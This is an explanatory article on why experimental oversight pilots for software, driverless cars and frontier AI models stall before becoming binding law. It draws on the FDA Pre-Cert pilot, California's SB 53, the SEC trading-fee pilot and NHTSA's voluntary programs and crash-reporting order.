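# Why experimental AI and software oversight pilots stall before becoming binding law

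## What a regulatory pilot is and how it can become law

A regulatory pilot is a time-limited trial in which a regulator applies a method of oversight to a small group of companies, often volunteers, to learn whether to adopt it generally. Since 2016, regulators in the United States and elsewhere have used pilots, voluntary reporting schemes and company pledges to try out oversight of software that works as a medical device, driverless vehicles, and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). A few of these experiments became binding law, many ended without a replacement, and others continue voluntarily.

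An oversight approach tried without a legal mandate can stall or become law. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began a pilot in which it assessed software makers as organizations, hoping to review their individual products more lightly. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers and that a new system would need legislation. In California, by contrast, a voluntary practice became law. By 2025 the major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks, which describe how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models, though no California law required it. That September the state enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, with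 a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged the voluntary practice and said it was making it compulsory because it was uneven.

A regulator's five-year trial produced no law, while documents that companies had written for themselves did. This is partly because an agency can bind companies only within the powers a legislature has given it, whereas a legislature can create new powers.

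### The instruments and how far they bind

The table runs from the instrument that binds least to the one that binds most. Only the last two are binding law.

| Instrument | What it is | What a company faces if it does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Practices or reports that companies may adopt | No legal penalty |
| Pilot with volunteers | A trial of a regulatory method on a limited group for a limited time | No penalty for staying out |
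| Guidance | An agency's published view of how to comply with the law | No penalty for departing from the guidance itself, though the underlying law still applies |
| Regulatory sandbox | An arrangement in which a regulator suspends or adapts some rules for selected companies, for a set period and under supervision | Loss of the special treatment, so that the ordinary rules apply again |
| Rule | A regulation that an agency issues under a statute | Enforcement and penalties |
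| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | Enforcement and penalties |

A pilot's place in this order can shift because "pilot" describes a purpose more than a legal form. The Australian Treasury (2025) defines a pilot program as a small-scale trial of a new policy or delivery approach, and one purpose it lists is deciding whether to scale the program up. In *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots for the Cabinet Office, the social researcher Roger Jowell (2003) took a stricter view and wanted officials to keep the word for rigorous early evaluations. He separated impact pilots, which measure a policy's effects, ideally against a control group, from process pilots, which explore how to run it. Few of the oversight experiments since 2016 would meet his standard. Most are closer to process pilots, which matters when an agency tries to write a rule.

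US federal agencies use a tool similar to a sandbox, the conditional waiver. *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes how it works. A company offers evidence that it can meet a rule's purpose by another method, and the agency exempts it on condition that it uses that method. Once the agency has granted enough waivers, it can compare the exempt companies with those following the rule. As in a sandbox, the rule still binds everyone else, which puts a sandbox closer to binding law than a pilot that relies on goodwill.

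Guidance is the hardest to classify. It includes an agency's interpretations of statutes and regulations and statements of how it intends to use its discretion. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) that companies may feel pressure to follow guidance even where the agency does not mean it to bind. Courts look at its effect when deciding whether to review it. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance that told staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits, in part because state authorities could ignore it and EPA could not base an enforcement action on it. The same court did review EPA guidance on air-pollution monitoring, despite a disclaimer that it was not binding, because it required state authorities to make up for weak monitoring rules through the terms of companies'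 permits. An agency that writes up a successful pilot as guidance and then treats it as an obligation therefore risks a lawsuit claiming that it made a rule without the required procedure.

### The first route: an agency rule

An agency can make a rule only if it has statutory authority, which it must cite in the notice that opens the rulemaking. An agency without that authority can often still run a pilot, because participants volunteer. Chien (2019), in *Rigorous Policy Pilots*, found that experimenting is unlikely, by itself, to create special legal hurdles. A regulator can therefore spend years testing a method that it cannot make binding, even if the pilot succeeds.

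If the agency has the authority, it drafts a proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the later steps. A "significant" proposal goes first to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that checks it against the president's policy preferences. If the rule would have large economic effects, the agency must also show that its benefits justify its costs. Estimating the benefits requires evidence that the new kind of review made products safer, but a process pilot can show only that inspectors managed to carry it out.

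As ACUS pointed out, companies that volunteer to adopt a practice may differ from those a mandate would cover, so good results among volunteers may not carry over. Agencies also can't easily enlarge the group, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires them to get approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The FDA's pilot, with nine companies, stayed just under that threshold.

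Presidents can add hurdles at this stage. Donald Trump has set a "ten-for-one" rule, which tells agencies to find ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. A proposal that clears the White House then appears in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and the public can comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must consider the comments and may change the text, withdraw the proposal, or leave it unfinished for years. If it goes ahead, it publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

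After publication, a court can still vacate a rule that is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's authority. Congress can overturn one by a joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, which gives such resolutions a fast track in the Senate, or forbid the agency to spend money on enforcing it. A rule that survives is fairly durable. Harvard's environmental and energy law program (Harvard EELP, 2025) explains that an agency generally has to go through the same process to undo a rule as to make it. Guidance lacks this protection, and voluntary programs are even easier to undo, since a new agency head can usually end one with an announcement.

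### The second route: a new statute

A legislature can give an agency the power it lacks or write a practice directly into law. In Congress, a member introduces a bill and a committee considers it. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Most bills never get out of committee, and any bill that has not passed when the two-year Congress ends expires.

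Pilots often run into trouble before a bill is even introduced. An agency can publish a report asking for new powers, as the FDA did, but it cannot introduce a bill, so a legislator has to care enough about the results to do it. States can move faster. The bill tracker FastDemocracy shows that California's SB 53 took less than nine months from its introduction on January 7, 2025 to its signing on September 29. But a governor can still veto a bill that the legislature has passed. A year earlier, Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, had vetoed a previous AI safety bill, SB 1047. CIO Dive reported that one of his objections was that it did not address smaller developers.

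Federal law can also preempt, or override, a state law. SB 53 includes a provision that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

The two routes can combine, because a statute often leaves the details to an agency, which then has to write a rule and face the hurdles of the first route. Congress can also push an agency from nonbinding measures toward binding ones. In 2015 it directed the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, to review its guidance periodically and incorporate it into regulations where practicable.

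Legislatures also create pilots, and their motives affect what happens next. The law professor William Wesley Patton observed that a pilot is often what remains when a sponsor cannot find the votes for a permanent program. His *The Unexamined Multi-Billion Dollar Business* (2014) adds that the label helps politicians keep their credibility when they face opposition. To become permanent, such a pilot must gain the majority it lacked at the start. It can instead lead to what another law professor, Kristen Underhill, calls terminal experimentation in *Broken Experimentation, Sham Evidence-Based Policy*, where policymakers exaggerate scientific uncertainty so that a trial can keep taking the place of a decision.

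### Four outcomes

On any given date, a pilot or voluntary framework is in one of four positions. It has been codified if a legislature or agency has written the practice itself into a statute or enforceable rule, as California did with safety frameworks. It has been replaced if a different binding instrument has taken over the same subject without adopting the method on trial. It is continuing if it remains voluntary, with no end date or with repeated extensions, as Underhill's terminal experiments do for as long as they run. It has lapsed if it expired, or officials withdrew or neglected it, and no binding successor followed.

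The categories are not always clearly separate. SB 53 counts as codification even though each company still writes its own framework, because the law now requires companies to have one, publish it and follow it.

A pilot that lapses has not necessarily failed. Jowell recommended that governments view a pilot that exposes a flawed policy as "a success rather than a failure", because it may have spared them a larger embarrassment later. FDA reviewers, for example, found that an appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, so enacting the original idea in full would have been a mistake. It is much easier to tell such a lapse from one that merely followed a change of priorities if the agency decided in advance what it would measure and which results would lead it to adopt or drop the method. Underhill proposes that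 policymakers also commit beforehand to act on the findings.

### Four explanations

Why do so many of these experiments stop short of binding law? The candidates are these.

1. Legal authority. The agency tests something that its statute does not let it require, and the legislature does not supply the missing power.
2. Turnover of officials. The people who started the experiment leave, and their successors have other priorities and can end it without a formal procedure.
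3. Weak design for producing evidence. The trial has too few participants, or no pre-specified criteria, and at the end nobody can show whether the method worked.
4. Companies' reasons to take part or stay out. Companies join, cooperate with or lobby for an oversight scheme when it serves them, and without their support it loses participants or votes.

The four explanations lead to different expectations. If authority is decisive, agencies that already had the power to make a rule should turn their pilots into binding rules more often than the FDA did. If turnover is decisive, programs should end soon after a change of leadership, whatever their results. If poor design is decisive, pilots should end without enough evidence to answer the question they were set up to study. The fourth explanation suggests that laws will pass where leading companies already do most of what a bill would require.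 SB 53 partly fits this. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the frontier developer Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups opposed it and three others opposed it unless amended.

A pilot can stall for several reasons at once, and one can lead to another. For example, an agency without authority has to rely on volunteers, and a few volunteers provide only limited evidence.

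The cases that follow are the well-documented ones, so they cannot show how often pilots succeed, and nobody has the figures that would. Patton found that neither the federal government nor any state legislature requires an annual count of pilots or their results. He searched federal legislation for "pilot project" and "pilot program" and got 387 hits for 1991–1992 and 704 for 2009–2010, but these counts measure how often legislators used the words and are weak evidence of how many pilots ran or what became of them. Neglect is probably more common than the documented cases suggest, because a pilot that officials simply stop working on may leave almost no documents, unlike one that ends in a statute or a final report.

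## Experimental rules in theory and in court, to 2020

In the decade before 2020, American legal scholars argued that federal agencies should experiment more often and design their experiments better. In *Experimental Rules* (2014), the law professor Zachary Gubler wanted agencies to write rules that expire on a set date and are designed to produce data in the meantime, so that agencies can base long-term policy on evidence. Unlike a pilot with volunteers, such a rule binds the companies it covers while it lasts.

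Gubler thought experimental rules work best when agencies adopt them, because courts already check agencies' reasoning. A court can strike down a permanent rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence, and an agency would find it hard to ignore the results of its own experiment. But he found that over ten years many agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted experimental rules less than 1% of the time.

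Gubler blamed interest groups for the shortage of experimental rules. A group that lobbies for a rule gets less out of one that will expire, and an experimental rule may also take more resources to adopt. In *Making Experimental Rules Work* (2015), he again attributed the shortage at least partly to interest-group opposition.

As a remedy, Gubler proposed that courts defer more to experimental rules during the trial phase. His example was an SEC rule that let certain large shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, vacated it in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*. Gubler argued that the costs and benefits were so uncertain that the SEC should have adopted the rule as an experiment and the court should have waited for the data. The drawback is that companies would have to obey a rule that a court would otherwise have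 struck down, and an agency with a weak case could protect its rule by giving it an expiry date.

Gubler also wrote the background report for Recommendation 2017-6 of the Administrative Conference (ACUS), *Learning from Regulatory Experience*. ACUS agreed that agencies learn by comparing companies, places or periods that have a rule with those that do not, but it was warier of assigning rules at random. Companies might buy expensive equipment to meet a rule that the agency then changes, people in the comparison group might get less protection, and companies that know they are in a trial might behave strategically. ACUS therefore wanted agencies to randomize only in limited circumstances and otherwise to study existing differences, such as those between firms on either side of a state border. It also advised agencies to ask Congress for legal authority where appropriate.

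Chien was more confident about the law. She found that courts had mostly upheld even pilots that randomly applied different rules to similar people, because learning what works is a legitimate government aim. As of 2019, no court had held a rule arbitrary merely because the agency was experimenting. Her six-step method for proposing a pilot still puts the agency's existing authority second, after choosing a question that matters and before designing the test.

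The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which became law early in 2019, requires agencies to plan evaluations of their programs but does not oblige them to follow the findings. Todd Rubin, an ACUS lawyer, argued in The Regulatory Review's series *Using Rigorous Policy Pilots to Improve Governance* that agencies could improve their methods by publishing these plans and inviting comments. Underhill complained that many evaluation mandates come without money or force, and that legislators can also block evidence they dislike. In 2017 Congress barred randomized trials of school voucher programs after one such trial had found no benefit.

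### What makes a pilot informative

A pilot can settle whether a regulator should adopt a method only if it has a comparison group, criteria fixed in advance, enough cases, a decision rule and an end date.

The comparison group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. If software failures fall during a trial of a new kind of review, the review may have worked, or developers may have acquired better tools. A group under the ordinary rules over the same period would show the effect of better tools alone.

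Setting criteria in advance stops an agency from picking the most flattering result afterwards. Suppose it tracks 20 independent measures and counts any result as real if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Even if the method has no effect, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one measure will look like a success. An agency that has not decided what to measure may also never collect the data. Patton describes a performance budgeting pilot that California's legislature ordered in 1993 for four state departments. The full report came late, and nobody ever reported the pilot's cost.

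A decision rule specifies what an agency will do based on the measures. For instance, the agency could commit to propose a permanent rule if products in the pilot fail no more often than products under ordinary review, and to drop the method if they fail twice as often. The expiry date then forces the agency to apply the decision rule. It also helps the public, as ACUS noted, because an agency that wants to keep the policy has to ask for comments again.

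Congress's auditors use a similar checklist. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, assessed a White House budget office pilot that aimed to cut the paperwork of federal grantees and contractors. It looked for five leading practices:

- clear and measurable objectives
- a method for assessing the pilot and gathering the data
- criteria for deciding whether and how to scale it up
- a plan for analyzing the data
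- two-way communication with the people affected

Only the design for grantees followed these practices, and only in part. The budget office rewrote the contractor design that June, and GAO accepted that the new version at least partly reflected all five practices. But in its 2019 follow-up, GAO found that the contractor half of the pilot had not produced sufficient or appropriate data to show whether the burden had changed.

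### What nine successes can prove

The rarer the failures a regulator worries about, the more cases a pilot needs. Suppose an agency tries a lighter form of review on nine products and none of them fails. If the products fail independently of one another and the true failure rate under this review is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^9. With a true failure rate of 10%, it would happen 39% of the time.

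To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, statisticians conventionally set that probability at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

Nine results with no failures rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 28%. If one of the nine had failed, the limit would have been about 43%.

For *n* products without a failure, the same calculation gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, this is roughly 3/*n* for larger samples, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

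| Products without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

An agency needs about 300 products with no failures to show a failure rate below 1%. The table also assumes that the products are drawn at random from the market. Products from volunteers are not, and several products from one company are not independent, because the same engineers built them using the same procedures.

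Comparing methods is just as hard with so few cases. Suppose 5% of products fail after ordinary review and 15% fail after the new kind. The new method's failure rate is three times as high, but there is still a 23% chance that nine products reviewed that way would all succeed.

In *How Federal Agencies Have Used Rigorous Policy Pilots to Learn* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Chien cited the FDA's nine-company pilot as an example of how much an agency can learn from a handful of case studies. A pilot of that size can help an agency learn how to run the new kind of review, but it cannot show whether the products that come out of it are safe enough.

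### The trading-fee pilot that a court struck down

An agency can get better evidence by making participation compulsory and assigning companies at random. The SEC tried this with stock-trading fees. Many exchanges charge a fee to the trader who accepts an offer and use it to pay a rebate to the trader who posted it. Critics worried that brokers chase rebates instead of seeking the best deal for their customers. Defenders replied that rebates encourage better price quotes. The SEC had capped the fees at $0.0030 per share since 2005 but did not know whether the system was working.

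In December 2018 the SEC adopted a pilot to test a lower fee cap and a ban on rebates. According to the D.C. Circuit's *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020), the SEC planned to put 1,460 randomly selected stocks into two equal test groups and use all other stocks as the control group. One test group would have a fee cap of $0.0010 and the other would have no rebates. The pilot would end after one year unless the SEC extended it for a second, and the SEC would collect data for six months before and after. The design was strong by the standards of the legal literature because it had random assignment, a large sample, a baseline and a sunset clause.

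The exchanges sued, arguing that the restrictions would apply to them but not to the off-exchange venues that compete with them for orders, and that the SEC had conceded the pilot might raise investors' costs. In June 2020 the court vacated the rule.

Senior Judge Harry Edwards, writing for the court, held that the SEC had no authority to issue a "one-off" regulation that imposes significant and uneven costs merely to find out whether there is a problem worth regulating. The SEC had pointed to its general power to make rules that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the securities laws. Edwards answered that "rules are not adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve". He gave five reasons why the pilot went too far. The SEC had never issued such a rule without authorization from Congress. It had no plan to regulate and took no side in the dispute over rebates. It admitted that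 it could not assess the pilot's effects in advance, and it did not know whether the data would be useful.

Most of these objections concern the design's lack of a statement of what the SEC would do with the results. The court stressed that the pilot was never a trial run of a new regulation. It distinguished a 1970 case in which it had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allow a two-year experimental telegram service, because there the agency was testing a feasible solution to an identifiable problem. Judge Cornelia Pillard concurred separately. According to Sherry (2020), a legal journalist, the concurrence took the view that the SEC can run experimental pilots without specific authorization but had to say more about why there was a problem and how the rule would help.

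So an agency can probably still run a compulsory experiment if it names the problem and tests a proposed answer. This is awkward for an agency that is unsure, since it has to commit to a theory before it has the evidence. The ruling also narrows Chien's reassurance of the year before. The court left open whether experimenting is arbitrary, because it had already found that the SEC lacked power. But an agency that compels companies to take part now has to show where Congress gave it the power to do so.

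An earlier SEC experiment, the tick-size pilot, had no such difficulty. It studied the smallest step by which a share price can move, known as the tick. Like the fee pilot, it was an experimental rule that applied to trading on the exchanges, but in 2012 Congress had directed the SEC to study how tick size affected the number of companies going public. The D.C. Circuit cited this difference in support of its conclusion.

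A regulator without a similar instruction from Congress can run a pilot with volunteers, which is legally safe but produces poor evidence about effects. It could instead run a compulsory randomized pilot, which would produce good evidence, but companies can challenge it in court before it starts.

### What Loper Bright changed

Agencies lost another source of leeway in 2024, when the Supreme Court abandoned the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, federal courts had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even where the judges would have read it differently. The SEC had asked for this deference in the fee case, but the court refused, ruling that an agency earns it only where Congress has delegated power. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 10*, a critique of the SEC's plan to rescind its climate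 disclosure rules, concludes that the courts, not the SEC, now interpret the limits of the agency's statutory authority.

Before 2024, an agency applying an old statute to a new technology could argue that its reading of the statute was reasonable. It now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. This changes little for a voluntary pilot, which binds nobody, but it matters when the agency wants to turn the pilot into a rule. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, so the wording of the statute matters more than it did.

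*Loper Bright* does not rule out Gubler's remedy, because he was mainly concerned with how strictly judges review an agency's reasoning and evidence. But the court in the fee case gave the SEC no extra latitude, even though it was reviewing the kind of experimental rule he wanted to encourage.

### Delay or experiment: which one entrenches interests?

Law explains only part of why experiments stall. In *Regulation of Emerging Risk* (*Vanderbilt Law Review*, 2016), the law professor Matthew Wansley argued that agencies miss the moment when they could regulate a new technology because they need a lot of information to justify a rule. While they wait, the industry consolidates and gains political allies, and by the time the agency has its evidence, the industry is strong enough to block the rule. Wansley applied this argument to fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. He proposed that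 agencies impose a moratorium on a risky technology while they organize experiments to learn how dangerous it is and how to reduce the danger. Such a moratorium would start from an identified risk, so it would avoid the main objection to the fee pilot, but the agency would still need a statute that lets it stop the technology.

The economist Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, raised a nearly opposite concern in 2026. In *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, he argued that experiments create the interests that make them hard to judge. Once officials launch one, companies invest and build businesses around its rules, while useful data takes years to arrive. By then people ask who would lose if the policy changed rather than whether it worked.

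Wallsten's main case is the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, through which the FCC lets commercial users share a band of radio spectrum with the military and other federal users. Cellular carriers and cable companies wanted different licensing terms, and several commissioners got around the disagreement by presenting the scheme as an experiment. In 2018 the FCC enlarged the license areas and lengthened the terms, which critics thought favored the carriers. Wallsten finds no sign that evidence prompted the change and sees it as a renegotiation between groups that the scheme had created. More than a decade of use has shown that the sharing technology works and causes little interference, but not whether the spectrum would be more valuable under another arrangement. At a panel in February 2026, the two sides could not agree on how to measure success.

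Some experiments do end, and he lists the conditions under which they do. The US Patent and Trademark Office extended one pilot repeatedly from 2013, then let it expire in December 2024 because no group cared enough to save it. Texas closed a health coverage program after arranging other coverage for its members. By this reasoning, a pilot with a few volunteers and no business that depends on it should be easy to drop, while a program that lets companies sell or operate something should attract defenders.

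Wansley and Wallsten agree that organized interests form before the evidence is available. Wansley therefore advises agencies to act early, while Wallsten advises them to set decision rules, exit terms and the burden of proof first. He doubts that they can, because officials often call a policy an experiment precisely when they cannot agree on what would count as success. His argument rests mostly on one case, which he chose because it shows the pattern unusually clearly.

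Energy Star, the label for energy-efficient appliances, does not fit either account neatly. Philip Weiser, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, explains in *Entrepreneurial Administration* (2017) that the Environmental Protection Agency started the program without a specific mandate from Congress. The agency relied on a general instruction in the Clean Air Act to develop "non-regulatory" ways to reduce air pollution, and later brought in the Department of Energy as a partner. Congress wrote the program into statute in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Weiser presents this as a model in which an agency tries something and Congress watches how it works, then decides whether to embrace, revise, reject or merely tolerate it.

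Manufacturers had little reason to organize against Energy Star in the years before 2005, because the label costs nothing to a company that ignores it and helps sell the products of one that earns it. Wansley argues that such a delay gives an industry time to organize, but his argument concerns rules that restrict the industry, so Energy Star falls outside its scope and does not refute it. The program fits Wallsten's argument better in that it lasted and companies had a stake in it, but it does not fit in that Congress gave it a settled place in law instead of leaving it provisional. Weiser does not say whether legislators were moved by evidence of energy savings or by companies that liked the label.

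The 2005 act also describes Energy Star as a voluntary program. It gave the program a firmer legal basis than an agency's discretion, but did not require any manufacturer to join.

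## US driverless car policy, 2016 to 2024

US oversight of driverless cars began with voluntary programs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Department of Transportation that regulates vehicle safety, could already set binding standards for cars and make manufacturers recall defective ones. But from 2016 to 2020 it relied mainly on asking developers of driverless cars for information. It did not order them to report until 2021, and then only about crashes.

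### Why NHTSA had no approval to give

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard and may then sell them without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) explains that the agency checks compliance afterwards by buying new cars from dealers and testing them, concentrating on the standards and models where a failure would do the most harm. The agency can also require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

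No federal vehicle safety standard covers an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis. A company can therefore put one into an otherwise compliant car without federal permission. This was still true when NHTSA published *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposal for a voluntary program that it withdrew in 2026. A car built without mirrors or a steering wheel does need an exemption, because it breaks standards that assume a human driver. In 2016 the law capped such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and some manufacturers told NHTSA that so few cars would produce too little data to make applying worthwhile.

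In its 2016 policy, NHTSA considered approving automated cars before sale, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with autopilots. Congress would have had to ban the sale of such cars until NHTSA approved them, and to create a process for analyzing their safety. The FAA pointed out that it deals with a few manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner, whereas carmakers bring out new models every year. NHTSA also admitted that at first it would have no objective measures for judging driving software and would have to rely on engineering judgment.

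NHTSA could set a safety standard for driving software under existing law, whereas requiring approval before sale would have needed a new law. The difficulty was technical. The law requires standards to be objective, and since the 1970s NHTSA has taken this to mean that a test must give identical results whenever someone repeats it under identical conditions. But a manufacturer can prepare for a test that never changes. If dummy pedestrians always step out at the same places on the track, the company can program the car to stop there, whether or not its sensors can detect them. NHTSA believed it could lawfully vary its tests, but it wanted Congress to confirm this.

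### The safety assessment letter of 2016

NHTSA issued the 2016 policy as guidance because that was quicker than making a rule. It mainly asked companies for a safety assessment letter on each automated system, covering 15 areas including cybersecurity, crash protection, ethics and testing methods. For each area, a company official would mark whether the system met the guidance, did not meet it, or the guidance did not apply, and then sign the letter. NHTSA wanted the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new feature on public roads, and a new one after any significant software update.

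NHTSA said it might make the letter compulsory through a later rule. It classed the letter as a "safety assurance" tool and thought it could introduce many such tools without new powers from Congress. A lack of statutory authority therefore explains why NHTSA did not approve cars, but not why the letter stayed voluntary.

The letter probably never came into use. NHTSA needed clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it could start collecting it, and began that process with a notice titled *Vehicle Performance Guidance*. In September 2017, under a new administration, the agency replaced the whole policy. Its later counts of company safety reports start with the new policy, so there is no set of 2016 letters to study.

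### The bills of 2017

Congress came close to making safety assessments compulsory in 2017. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on September 6, after its Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the bill 54–0. The bill would have required NHTSA to write a rule within two years making developers submit assessments, but the agency could not have kept a car off the road while it reviewed them. In return, the bill would have raised the number of vehicles each manufacturer could exempt from federal safety standards, in steps, from 2,500 to 100,000 a year. It would also have preempted state rules on the design, construction and performance of automated vehicles.

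In October the Senate Commerce Committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, from the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Gary Peters. It offered a similar bargain, with a limit of 80,000 exempt vehicles. The sponsors hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, but Democrats including Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey objected.

Senators who opposed the AV START Act objected mainly to preemption, as did safety groups. The bill would have stopped states from regulating how the cars performed before any federal standard existed to replace their rules. Critics also objected to the number of vehicles it would have exempted from existing safety standards, and to its weak treatment of partly automated cars, which need a human to supervise them. Trial lawyers and their allies in the Senate wanted to stop companies from using arbitration clauses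 to keep injured passengers out of court. In March 2018, while the dispute continued, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Supporters tried and failed to attach the bill to a year-end spending package that December, and it expired with that Congress in January 2019.

Hardly anyone opposed the safety assessments, but the requirement to file them failed because the sponsors had put it in the same bill as preemption and the exemptions. Preemption is still contentious. Brooks (2026), the director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, made much the same objection to a new bill of the same name.

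### The self-assessments, 2017 onwards

In September 2017, NHTSA issued *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance that replaced the letter with a voluntary safety self-assessment, which companies publish and do not have to send to the agency. It covers 12 areas instead of 15. On its page *Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA explained that it had dropped privacy, ethics, and registration and certification because they were speculative and outside its authority. It also removed the four-month wait and stressed that nothing in the guidance was enforceable. It asked states not to write any of the guidance into their own laws, which discouraged one way a voluntary practice can become binding.

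Companies were slow to publish safety self-assessments. Some months after the launch, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog could find only one, from Google's sister company Waymo, and complained in *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that it read like a marketing brochure. NHTSA listed 12 organizations by early 2019 and 16 by that November, when 62 companies had permits to test in California alone, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019). In October 2024, seven years after the launch, NHTSA identified 59 companies working on automated driving in the United States, of which 27 had published something, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

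A reader could learn little from the reports about whether a system was safe. The guidance set goals but no measures, each company chose its own format, and nobody at NHTSA checked the contents. In FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, a staff member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents, said some were detailed and technical and others were "marketing brochures". The reports also went out of date quickly, because driving software changes constantly and NHTSA knew of no company that had fully updated its report. The 2016 policy had asked for a new letter after each major update to avoid this. NHTSA's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, still listed Apple in August 2026, two years after Apple had abandoned its car project. NHTSA had removed nine dead links from the index, including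 Uber's and Lyft's.

According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, states that require a permit for testing reviewed the reports before issuing one, and NHTSA staff used them to prepare for research meetings with companies. In the same filing, NHTSA cut the number of new reports it expected each year from 20 to four.

After investigating the death in Tempe, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require anyone testing an automated system on public roads to submit a self-assessment, and that it evaluate whether the safeguards were adequate. Board member Jennifer Homendy said at the meeting that NHTSA had "put technology advancement here before saving lives". NHTSA's acting administrator rejected the recommendation in March 2020, when the agency had been without a Senate-confirmed head for more than three years. NHTSA (2020) said that developers had not agreed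 on how to evaluate such reports for safety, not that it lacked the power to require them, and promised to reconsider once developers had agreed.

This left NHTSA waiting for an evaluation method that it could not develop without better data. When the agency's paperwork clearance came up for renewal in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, suggested that companies should at least say where they would publish their crash records and the amount of driving those records covered. NHTSA replied that a renewal could not change the guidance, and it left the contents as they had been since 2017.

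### AV TEST, 2020

NHTSA's next voluntary program, the Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing (AV TEST) Initiative, began as a pilot in the summer of 2020, and its public online map opened that September. Companies and states could enter where testing was taking place, with details such as vehicle types, routes and the number of cars. Fortuna (2020) noted that each company chose which of these details to provide, so the map did not show all the testing in the country.

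By January 2021 the agency had turned the pilot into a full program. It announced in *U.S. Department of Transportation Announces Expansion of AV TEST Initiative* that participation had grown from nine states and nine companies to 52 organizations, made up of 26 companies, three associations, and state and local governments. It cited only this interest in joining as evidence for expanding, and did not report what it had learned from the pilot. Still, 26 companies joined in seven months, a faster response than the self-assessments ever got, probably because filling in a map takes much less work than the 600 hours that NHTSA estimated for a self-assessment.

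The announcement described the tool as showing the "safety performance" of automated driving, but the tool did not collect the data needed to do so. When the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, argued that voluntary reporting undermined the program's aims, NHTSA answered that compulsory reporting was outside the project's scope, as was any information it would use to evaluate safety. Land Line's *NHTSA cannot require AV TEST Initiative participation, agency claims* reported that the association found this answer confusing. NHTSA had set the project's scope itself, and it soon showed that it could compel companies to report.

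### The Standing General Order of 2021

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 manufacturers and operators to report crashes. It issued this Standing General Order under the part of the Safety Act that lets the agency demand information when it looks for defects. Because this is a power to investigate, NHTSA did not have to propose a rule or justify its costs and benefits, and the order took effect almost at once.

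The order covered automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises. Companies had to report a crash if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. They originally had one day to do so if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they also had to report lesser crashes monthly. Companies that failed to report faced fines of up to $22,992 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series.

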